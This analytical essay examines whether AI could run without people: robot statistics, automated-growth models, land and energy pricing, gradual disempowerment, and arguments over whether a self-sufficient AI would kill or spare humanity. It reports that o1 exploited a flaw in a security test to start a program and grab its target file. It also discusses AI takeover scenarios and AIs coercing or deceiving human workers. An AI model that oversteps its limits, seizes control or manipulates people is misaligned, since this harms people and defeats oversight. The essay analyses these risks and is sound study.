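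### How much machines do in 2026

Factories worldwide were using a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). That is 9% more than in 2024 and over twice the number seven years earlier. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that do a narrow job in a space engineers have arranged around them. Sales of professional service robots, which work mainly outside manufacturing, rose 24% to almost 250,000 in 2025, and the federation reports that 117,000 of those were for transport and logistics.

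Humanoid robots are much rarer, but their numbers are growing faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier. Makers shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Chinese companies accounted for more than 97% of shipments in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

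Few of these humanoids do the kind of work a self-sufficient AI would need. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of the year went into entertainment, performance, research and collecting training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Investors have also noticed how few do such work. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reported that Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, had shelved a stock market listing and that Chinese regulators were slowing a rush of listings by humanoid companies.

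Factories described as unmanned have usually had people in them. In the 1970s a Japanese government study planned a factory in which ten workers would replace about 750. In 1980 the machinery maker Fanuc announced a plant where robots would build other robots "virtually without human intervention", as Freitas and Zachary (1981) put it. It was to open with 100 supervisory staff, and Fanuc expected 200 people to be enough for an output that would ordinarily take more than ten times as many. Whether such a plant could sustain itself without people depends on what those 200 do. If they repair unfamiliar faults and deal with suppliers, the factory depends on them as much as an ordinary factory depends on its much larger workforce.

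AI has made robots easier to control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that large language models now run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Other models learn dexterity from recordings of people operating robots remotely, and can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Folding laundry is hard for a machine because cloth lies differently each time, but it is still much easier than working out why a pump in a chip factory has started to vibrate and repairing it.

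### Was the 2023 prediction right?

Richards and colleagues expected robotics to lag because software is quick to copy and can be optimised automatically, whereas progress in robotics also requires better hardware.

So far they have mostly been right. By August 2026, as Binder notes, AI had produced original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. No comparable change had taken place in mining, power generation or construction. The stock of factory robots grew by 9% in 2025. The number of humanoid robots is growing much faster, but from a very small base, and most buyers did not want them for useful labour.

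Their reasoning is less reassuring about the future, because a robot's controller is software, and a breakthrough in control could spread to every compatible robot within days. How much that would improve robots depends on whether they are limited mainly by their software or their hardware.

Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their hardware, and Binder agrees. Binder's best evidence comes from devices that people control. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such crude hardware, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do it too.

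Lee gives more weight to the physical advantages humans have over robots. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply the right force to an object it has never held before. A human body also works for decades and heals small injuries, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

The remote-control evidence is convincing about what machines can do in a single session, but it is weak evidence of how long they last, because people maintain all that equipment. Durability would matter even more to a self-sufficient AI than to a business. Suppose every hour of robot work causes wear that takes another robot half an hour to repair. The repair work causes wear at the same rate, so each useful hour takes two hours of robot time in total. If an hour of work required an hour of repairs, the robots would spend all their time repairing one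 another. Better software could reduce the repairs needed by handling equipment more carefully and diagnosing faults earlier, but parts such as motors would still wear out.

### How fast could a robot industry grow?

Few robots exist that could replace a maintenance crew, but that could change quickly if robots built more robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy without human workers could expand if someone had built AGI, by which he means AI that can do human work at a competitive cost.

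His method uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. An economy that makes its own workers can use any output left after replacing used-up materials and worn-out machinery to build more machinery.

In an invented example, an economy with a single industry has 60 tonnes of machinery and makes 100 tonnes of goods a year. It uses 50 tonnes of those goods as materials and fuel, and 6 tonnes to replace worn-out machines. If the other 44 tonnes all become new machinery, the stock grows at 44/60, or 73%, a year, and continuous growth at that rate would double it in about 11 months. If people consume half of the 44 tonnes, doubling takes almost two years. With many industries, the calculation finds the fastest rate at which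 all of them can grow together.

Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American production methods from 2017 could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years including construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive would barely change the result, because they would be a small fraction of total output. He expects such robots to be cheap anyway. A robot that cost $30,000 and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, but it can't replace a worker.

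Growth would be slower at first, because today's economy has few autonomous robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to roughly tens of millions a year within a few years.

The 1980 lunar factory was supposed to grow at a similar pace. Freitas and Zachary assumed that a 100-ton "seed" would produce its own weight in machinery each year. Davidson and MacAskill, researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider much faster growth in *When will AI transform the physical world?* They discuss a path from people working under AI direction, to robots that reproduce themselves, to manufacturing with atomic precision, and examine the case for output that doubles every week.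 Weekly doubling is much more speculative than yearly doubling because it would need production technology nobody has yet built, whereas yearly doubling needs only machines that can do what human workers already do.

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study from the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) consider the nearer future, when people would still be running the factories. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling output every six months. They warn against extending that trend, because most humanoids still couldn't do much useful work. In the mature robot-arm industry, production was doubling only every eight years.

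They then suppose that, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly become useful enough to create enormous demand. They think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. The scarcest parts would be precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them, and the world's current output of some types would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries.

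Those numbers are lower than Binder's, partly because Denain and Rivière look at specific types of robot and leave out robots building robots. But ten million humanoids a year, if they worked, could still staff a great many mines and power stations.

### What could slow it down

Binder's tables show how much one industry buys from another, but not how many suppliers can make a particular part. In a table of 402 industries, a machine that only one company knows how to build looks much like any other equipment, but it could hold up growth for years even if it made up a tiny share of spending. The United States faced a similar delay on a smaller scale when it built a synthetic rubber industry during the Second World War, which Denain and Rivière note took four years even with massive government funding.

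Much of the knowledge in a chip factory is also tacit, meaning that workers have never written it down. Lee gives the example of specialists in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it would be profitable, and that future AIs may be good enough at experimenting to rediscover any knowledge the training misses. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, so expanding production faster would certainly be profitable. Lee doubts that replacing workers would help much, since the routine tasks in these factories are probably automated already. Lee and Cotra disagree partly about whether the remaining human work is mostly labour or mostly expertise.

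Raw materials look like a weaker limit. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output in Binder's automated economy, so even much more expensive ore would not slow it much. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to closer to two years. An economy on that scale would also disrupt wages and food prices and release a lot of heat.

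Permits and regulation could be a bigger obstacle, because the law governs who may open a mine, connect a power plant or send out a truck without a driver. Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts it could stop deployment everywhere.

Binder has another answer to the objection that some jobs will resist automation. If machines could do 19 of every 20 tasks, the people who had done those 19 could move to the remaining one, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument that leftover tasks would not prevent explosive growth, but an economy could grow that much without becoming self-sufficient. If it still needed people for one task in every 20, it would stop if they died. Binder expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then, but his growth figures do not show that they would.

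### When might it happen?

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably keep running and growing for centuries. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

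Lee bases his caution on machines he has written about. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he knows of no major technical obstacle. Self-driving taxis also took far longer than their early success suggested. He thinks that once a humanoid robot with human abilities exists, it would take another 10 to 20 years to get to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

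Cotra expects AI to become much more capable and companies to automate the physical and digital parts of the supply chain at the same time. She also thinks very intelligent AIs might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would remove the need for most of the supply chain, but nobody has shown that they could replace it, and Lee thinks developing them could take decades.

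These are personal judgements, and neither comes from a model of the whole chain. Lee's examples are good evidence about products that had to make money one city at a time, but weaker evidence about a period in which AI could do much of the engineering. Cotra's shorter timeline requires progress at every link in the chain, including dull ones that attract little investment. Ten years seems possible but fast, given how few robots did unsupervised repair work in 2026.

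Lee says he would shorten his estimate if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even with poor hands, and Cotra says she would lengthen hers if general-purpose robotics stagnated. The number of robots shipped in 2026 fits Cotra's estimate better, but the way they are used fits Lee's, so sales to factories and warehouses over the next few years should be more informative than total shipments. Cotra also expects a period when nobody can be sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because people would still be doing odd jobs along the chain and it would be unclear how hard they were to replace.

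### Who would have to choose it?

Full automation would take a great many separate decisions. Mining companies would have to let machines repair other machines, grid operators give up their line crews, and chip makers hand over knowledge they now guard from competitors. Regulators would have to license unstaffed plants. Someone would have to let AI order parts, design replacements and direct robots across company boundaries without a person approving each step. Otherwise the machines might all exist but be unable to work together.

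Some governments are already encouraging some of the automation this would require. China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes robotics central to the country's industrial system, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). The plan aims for economic growth, and a country can get most of that growth without replacing every worker.

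Businesses may have little reason to automate the last few tasks. If a technician visits a plant twice a year, a robot to do the same job might never be worth designing. Freitas and Gilbreath expected automation on Earth to go only as far as it was profitable, and thought the main advantage of a factory with no people was that it could work where people could not live. By that reasoning, industry that needs no people might come first from projects in deserts, on the seabed or in space, or from armies that wanted to keep supplies flowing during a war. Cotra expects competition to drive the AI industry to automate within a couple of years of the technology allowing it. She may be right about chip factories, where demand is intense, but the argument is harder to extend to every maker of pumps and lubricants.

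### Could people do the rest?

An AI would not need full automation to keep itself running if people did the remaining work. They might do it for ordinary wages, perhaps without knowing their employer was an AI, or because the AI threatened them. Lee imagines workers wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. He hopes people would refuse, but thinks such a society could be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything.

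Whether AI could keep itself running depends heavily on how many human workers it would still need. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. She can imagine automation reducing this to thousands, at which point an AI might manage with a small group of prisoners or willing collaborators. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few, because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile can do 99% of the work, someone still has to be in Chile to do the other 1%. Settling this would require a detailed map of the supply chain, which Cotra would like researchers to make and update as automation spreads.

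Forced labour would also be a poor way to run the most delicate parts of the supply chain. A little contamination can ruin a batch of wafers in a chip factory, and a technician who understands a machine better than the guard does can damage it without getting caught. An AI that supervised every movement might prevent some of this, but it would need to know the job well enough to spot sabotage, and by then it might be close to doing the job with robots.

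Partial automation could therefore be enough for an AI to take over, but the AI would still need human workers to keep running. To last beyond one generation of workers, it would have to let them have children or finish replacing them with machines before they grew too old to work.

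## Could people be priced out of food, land and energy?

AI could do enough paid work to weaken the position of anyone who lives on a wage long before it could run without people. If the owners of machines could then outbid other people for land and energy, some people might starve without anyone attacking them or breaking the law. Famines have happened in a similar way. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had nearly as much food in 1943 as in earlier years, and that perhaps three million people died there mainly because rice prices had risen far beyond their wages.

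### Work that does not pay for food

Economists often answer fears of mass unemployment with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties both gain if each concentrates on the work that means giving up the least other work. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or sort 20 crates of fruit, while a person can write one report or sort two crates. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up five reports for every crate it sorts, while the person gives up only half a report. It therefore makes sense for the person to sort crates and the AI to write reports.

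The person has a job, but the price of AI limits what the job can pay. The AI could sort the same two crates in six minutes, so if an hour of its time costs $1, nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues more generally that comparative advantage implies people gain from trade, but not that they gain enough to buy food.

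If AI time were scarce and cost $500 an hour, the same person could earn up to $50 for sorting two crates. Wages therefore depend on how cheap AI labour becomes. The economist Anton Korinek (2021) reasons that once machines can replace workers, competition ties wages to the cost of using the machines, which could be less than a person needs to survive.

### Why land matters more than machinery

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, set out a simple model of an economy in which machines can replace workers completely:

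Y = F(K, H + M)

Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, H is human labour and M is machine labour. Because H and M are added together, one more machine worker has the same effect on wages as one more human worker. Adding machine workers raises output but lowers wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. Wages can return to their old level if investors add capital as fast as machine workers multiply, although wages will make up a shrinking share of total income.

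Nobody can add land in the same way. Epoch AI's essay includes it as a separate ingredient:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, L is all labour, human and machine, and W is the fixed amount of land. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which here is a × Y / L. Suppose c is 0.1, so that landowners receive 10% of all income, and that labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while technology stays the same. Output then grows about 500-fold, and wages fall by only about half. Technology that doubled output would reverse that fall.

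Rents are a bigger problem because they rise in step with output, about 500-fold, so a day's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. In the model, better technology doesn't make land more affordable, because it raises wages and rents in the same proportion. Workers could afford more and more manufactured goods while becoming unable to afford the land that grows their food. Higher yields would help, and so would food that needs hardly any land, such as protein from microbes grown in tanks. But growing food in tanks takes energy, which the machines would also use.

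According to Epoch AI's essay, innovation will probably keep ahead of scarcity for a while, perhaps for many years after AI can do every job. The essay argues that this cannot last forever, since even 1% annual growth in productivity would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Before the Industrial Revolution, falling wages eventually levelled off because hungry workers died and labour became scarcer. If machines could do the same work with fewer resources than a human body needs, wages could fall below what people need to survive.

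The essay's guess is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These figures are hunches about an economy with no precedent, not results from the model. The essay does not predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity instead of wages.

### One hectare, two bidders

A hypothetical example shows how machines would outbid people for land. The world has roughly one hectare of cropland (100 metres by 100 metres) for every five people. A hectare of solar panels in a sunny place might supply 100 kilowatts on average, enough for 100 machine workers if each uses one kilowatt, including its share of a data centre's power.

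Suppose labour of any kind now sells for $1 an hour. A machine that works 8,000 hours a year earns $8,000. If its hardware, panels and repairs cost $7,000 a year, its owner has $1,000 left for land, so the owner of 100 machines can pay up to $100,000 a year for the hectare. A person who works 2,000 hours a year earns $2,000, so five people could offer only $10,000, even if they spent everything they earned on rent.

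Different laws would give the five people very different lives, even with the same machines and the same prices:

| Rule | Who uses the hectare | What happens to the five people |
|---|---|---|
| They own no land and receive no support | Machines | They cannot pay for food grown on land at this price |
| They own the hectare | Whoever they choose | They can farm it, or let it for $100,000 and rent another |
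| The government taxes half of all land rent | Machines | The tax on two such hectares pays the rent on a third, which feeds them |
| The law reserves the hectare for farming | Farmers | Machine owners cannot bid, so food stays cheaper |

People who own enough land to feed themselves are protected however much the price of land rises. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell their land anyway, because they may be less patient than AIs and because an AI that could earn more from the land would offer more than any human buyer. They suggest that limits on selling land to AIs may be necessary, which would create a kind of human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would need permanent rights to a continuing supply of it. Another option is an income that rises with the prices of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that taxing land does not reduce its supply, so a government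 could in principle use such a tax to compensate everyone who lost out without making the economy less efficient.

The example exaggerates the pressure on farmland, because solar panels and computers don't need fertile soil. The Sahara covers about 900 million hectares, enough at this density for 90 billion machine workers, or roughly 25 times the human workforce. Owners would probably build on cheap desert before expensive farmland, except where they wanted to be near cities, water or existing power lines.

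### What data centres have done to electricity bills

Data centres already compete with households for electricity, and some of the clearest figures come from PJM, which runs the grid and wholesale power market in all or part of 13 American states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in later years, and households cover those payments through their bills. According to *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), an article for an Illinois consumer group, the auction price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Customers of two large Illinois utilities, one of them outside PJM, paid about 29 to 50% more for their electricity supply in 2026 than two years earlier.

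Howland (2026) reported in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that PJM's independent market monitor linked nearly half of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four auctions to data centres. Some of those data centres have not been built yet. In November, the monitor and several states' consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from its forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, 2026).

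The effect on a typical household is noticeable but far from life-threatening. PECO, a Pennsylvania utility, said that a household using 700 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $8.91 more from December 2026, an increase of 5.36% (Edwards, *Pennsylvania's Largest Utility Company Raising Prices Due to Data Centers*, 2026). PECO blamed rising demand and the closure of power plants, and PJM said that the demand came mainly from data centres. Data centres make up a smaller share of the whole market than of the auctions, accounting for 9% of PJM's wholesale costs in the first part of 2026 (Howland, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, 2026). Companies can also build more power plants, so some of the increase may be temporary, unlike an increase in the price of land.

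In response to the anger over bills, PJM proposed that, from June 2027, new customers using at least 50 megawatts arrange their own generating capacity or lose power first when the grid runs short. It would also exclude those without their own capacity from the auctions that set everyone else's prices. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, credits pressure from consumer advocates, governors and federal regulators for the plan. In August the plan still needed federal approval and depended on states to decide how to share the remaining costs. Much like the rules in the hectare example, it would change who pays and who goes without power.

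Disputes over water and land are more local. Water is harder to move than electricity, so a data centre that uses little water by national standards can still affect its neighbours' supply in a dry county. Illinois residents have filled public meetings to object to data centres' noise and their effect on water supplies, and Sherman's group supports giving communities a say over where companies build. But a town that keeps a data centre out still pays higher electricity prices, because the auctions cover many states.

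The buildings take up little land. If a one-gigawatt data centre occupied 500 hectares, a thousand of them would cover half a million hectares, or about 0.03% of the world's cropland. Powering them entirely with solar panels at the density in the earlier example would take about 10 million hectares, still less than 1%. The AI industry would therefore have to be many times larger than this to threaten the world's food supply by competing for farmland.

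### An economy without human customers

Today's data centres belong to companies owned by people and mostly serve human customers. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a future in which people do not or cannot own advanced AIs. They call the resulting competition between humans and AIs a Malthusian race, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until food runs short. Both humans and AIs need resources to survive and multiply, but advances in technology keep making AIs better at turning energy and metal into more AI, while human biology barely changes.

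People might not notice that they were losing the competition for resources. At first the AIs would mostly need things people don't, such as silicon, and people would benefit from cheap goods. Later the AIs would bid up the price of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could eventually fall without mass starvation, because people who could not afford space and education for children might have fewer.

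*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a related danger, the economic displacement of humans, in which most people would have "no power to bid for the continued preservation of the human species". In this scenario, companies that run themselves first replace human institutions in fields like finance and manufacturing, perhaps because idealistic founders want more efficiency or transparency. Others take over mining, oil drilling and forestry. Once these companies can get everything they need from one another, people have nothing left to withhold from them.

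Critch and Krueger do not think that losing most trade to machines would by itself threaten human survival. But people can live only within a narrow range of physical conditions, so a machine economy that grew without regard for people could kill them by using up resources or releasing waste, even if no single person or AI planned it. In ARCHES, the leading companies could prevent this by providing people with something like welfare and environmental protection, but they would need a reason other than people's economic usefulness. Critch later told several stories about this kind of disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

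This scenario is more convincing as an account of how people could lose their leverage than of how they would all die. It requires an economy that can run without human work, which may be decades away, and companies that no human owner or government controls. If people kept either ownership or the power to regulate, they could still limit pollution and set aside land, even if nobody needed their labour.

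### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose both even if no AI tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. As AI becomes a cheaper substitute in each of these roles, institutions face less pressure to keep people satisfied. Companies and countries that kept human decision-makers might also lose ground to rivals that replaced them with AI.

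David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, told Robert Wiblin that democracies had spread because countries that educated and empowered their citizens had stronger armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. This account leaves out the strikes, revolts and moral campaigns that also won people rights, but those methods would weaken too. Strikes work because employers need workers, and a government with an army of machines would not need soldiers willing to fire on a crowd.

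Tom Davidson of Forethought doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own capital, and that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If AIs do earn wages, competition among countless copies might keep them low, and governments could tax them at more than 50%. A reader commenting on the online version of *Gradual Disempowerment* similarly expects AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to shareholders. Davidson thinks it is more likely that a few rich or powerful people would control almost everything. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep their power, and honest AIs could warn them that they were losing it.

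Davidson's argument is a strong reply to the claim that nobody would remain in charge, but it does little to reassure people who own nothing. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work. If work no longer paid, losing an investment or a state pension could leave them with no income at all, so people would depend far more on courts and governments to protect their claims. Davidson's reply also relies on AIs doing roughly what their owners want. He found the argument for gradual disempowerment more convincing when he imagined AIs that did not seek power but subtly flattered their users and neglected their real interests.

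*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for leaving out mechanisms, and notes that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. But people who were becoming poorer might riot, vote for bans or stop buying what AI companies sell. Any of these could slow progress before people lost the power to stop it.

### From poverty to extinction

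*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which AI takes over people's jobs until they cannot afford what they need to survive. For that to cause extinction, everyone would have to lose access to food, including people who don't buy it.

Around two billion people live on small farms, and many of them grow much of what they eat. A fall in wages would not take away their fields, but they could lose them in other ways. Many have no formal title to their land, and governments sometimes lease such land to companies. Debt could force them to sell, or an industrial user upstream could take their water. The land tax that economists favour could ruin a family with a valuable field and no cash, unless the law exempted such families. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands cleared thousands of families from their farms in the eighteenth and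 nineteenth centuries, largely to make room for more profitable sheep. Most of those families moved elsewhere, which would be impossible if the same thing were happening everywhere.

Preventing extinction would take very little land. The highest published estimate of a minimum viable population is about 40,000 people. At a fifth of a hectare each, they would need 8,000 hectares, a square about nine kilometres on a side. Even at the earlier example's annual rent of $100,000 a hectare, this would cost $800 million a year, which one rich person or a small government could pay. For prices alone to cause extinction, every person, government and AI able to pay would have to refuse, and everyone who owned suitable land would have to choose not to live on it.

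Feeding everyone would cost far more, but a growing economy could afford it. If landowners receive 10% of all income and growing everyone's food takes a tenth of all land by value, the rent on that land is 1% of output, however large the economy becomes. Because land prices rise as the economy grows, supporting everyone would take more than the vanishingly small share of wealth that is often claimed. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that land's share of income could grow if machines and labour are poor substitutes for it. Even if landowners eventually received nearly all income, the rent would be about 10% of output, which a government could afford if it wanted to.

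A decline through low birth rates would be slow. If each generation were 30% smaller than the last, eight billion people would take about 34 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to fall to 40,000. Groups that still wanted large families, and could feed them, would make up a growing share of the population. For humanity to die out this way, birth rates would have to stay low in every group for centuries, even as governments and parents saw what was happening.

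Critch is much more worried. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he estimates a 50% chance that the gradual automation of industry will cause human extinction, and a further 35% chance that losing control of an early advanced AI will. He expects the deaths to come from pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some combination of them, and thinks the last people could die in the 2040s. He assumes 1% to 10% of people will accept machines as humanity's successors and gain power by helping them. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of AI developers, some of whom told him humanity probably did not deserve to survive.

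One commenter replied that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the harder task would be getting them to agree that it was coming. That seems right as long as those people keep their power. Critch's forecast also requires more than falling wages and expensive land, since pollution or war would have to kill the people who could still afford food, land and energy. His 50% is a personal judgement, not calculated from a model of how this would happen.

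### Who would have to give up what?

The first choice that would make this possible is to let machines, or companies run by machines, own unlimited land and energy supplies. AIs generally cannot own property in their own names, but a company whose human directors approved whatever an AI suggested could buy farmland under existing law. A ban on sales to such companies would also have to cover long leases and hidden owners. Korinek and Stiglitz add that any such protection depends on AIs respecting property rights even when they are powerful enough to ignore them.

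Redistribution would also have to end, which could happen through neglect. Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal incomes and payrolls, and much of that would disappear if wages collapsed. A government that wanted to keep paying for pensions and welfare would have to tax land, capital or AI instead, against the wishes of owners who had just become much richer. Those taxes would be easier to pass while most people still earned wages and could strike.

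Finally, people would have to lose political control. Critch wants to prevent this by strengthening farming, healthcare, education and other industries that serve people, so that those industries have the money and a commercial reason to lobby for human survival. When another commenter asked how they could keep their influence without economic, political or military power, Critch agreed that they could not, and said that people must keep some of that power to survive. Elected governments could restore welfare or buy back farmland even after wages had collapsed, as long as the police and armed forces, human or machine, still obeyed them.

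## Would an AI that no longer needed people have reason to kill or spare them?

High prices for land and energy would probably not kill everyone, because one willing owner with a few thousand hectares could keep a small population alive. The prospects are worse if an AI controls all the land and doesn't care who lives on it. If one or more self-sufficient AIs had taken over, they would no longer need people alive, and no court or army could enforce people's claims. Human survival would then depend mostly on what the AIs wanted.

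Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that an AI that no longer needed people would kill them. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth will die". In an online supplement, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the title does not mean they are completely certain, but that AI is "overwhelmingly more likely" to kill everyone. Their two main reasons, given elsewhere in the supplement, are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly.

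### Reasons to kill

Soares said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that most goals are easier to achieve in a transformed world, and that people could not live through most transformations. He expects such a transformation to kill even people in the Amazon or near the North Pole. Wanting to transform the world leads to extinction more directly than any other motive for killing, because an AI that ruined the air or blocked the sunlight would not have to find people to kill them, as it would if it wanted to shoot everyone.

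An AI might also want the matter in people's bodies or the resources they live on. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". This is a weak motive because all human bodies together weigh about 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. All living things together store more that an AI could use. Soares recalls, from an old calculation he did not recheck, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. But an AI could burn the biosphere only once, and solar collectors would gather as much energy in a few weeks. Land and sunlight give an AI a stronger reason to displace people because they remain useful.

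The third motive Soares gives for killing people is fear of a rival. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and he thinks killing them would be easier than guarding against them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humans using less than a trillionth of its resources. The AI could also destroy the chip factories, which people would need years or decades to rebuild, and leave the people alone. Soares's argument is stronger for an AI that has only just taken control, or has only partly done so, and does not yet have the resources to watch everyone.

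This assumes that the AI wants to expand. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building AIs that are never satisfied with a little. He says that if an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test of OpenAI's o1 model. The program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start, and o1 found a flaw in the test system, started the program itself and retrieved the file it had to capture. This is good evidence that training produces persistence, but o1's task had an end, so the example does not show that the same training produces a desire for unlimited energy. Yudkowsky would reply that an AI with modest aims might still build a successor whose aims were not modest, and if several AIs shared power,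 a single one that wanted to expand could be enough to endanger people unless the others stopped it.

### What sparing people would cost

The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*. The Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of it, so the share it receives is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 km and orbits 149.6 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, or 174,000 terawatts (trillion watts). Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 0.8 terawatts, roughly one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

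That figure covers only the energy in people's food, and crops turn very little of the sunlight they receive into food. With one hectare of cropland for every five people and an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, each person's food takes about 400 kilowatts of sunlight, 4,000 times what the body uses. The crops also need a climate in which water is liquid, and that takes nearly all the sunlight the Earth now gets. An AI could instead move people into sealed shelters and grow food under lamps. At an illustrative 10 kilowatts per person, sheltering everyone would take about four times as much energy as humanity uses today.

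| What the AI provides for eight billion people | Power (terawatts) | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| The energy in their food | 0.8 | 2 parts in a quadrillion |
| Sealed shelters with food grown under lamps | 80 | 2 parts in ten trillion |
| Sunlight on existing cropland, without the climate it depends on | 3,200 | 8 parts in a trillion |
| All the sunlight the Earth now receives | 174,000 | 4.5 parts in ten billion |

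Even the figure in the last row may be too low. Suppose the AI surrounded the Sun with orbiting solar collectors (a Dyson swarm). Because the Earth moves, a permanent gap to let sunlight reach it would have to be a ring along the Earth's whole orbit. The ring would let out at least 0.004% of the Sun's light, almost 100,000 times as much as the Earth receives. Collectors that turned edge-on whenever they passed in front of the Earth would lose much less light, but something would have to keep them doing this for as long as people lived there.

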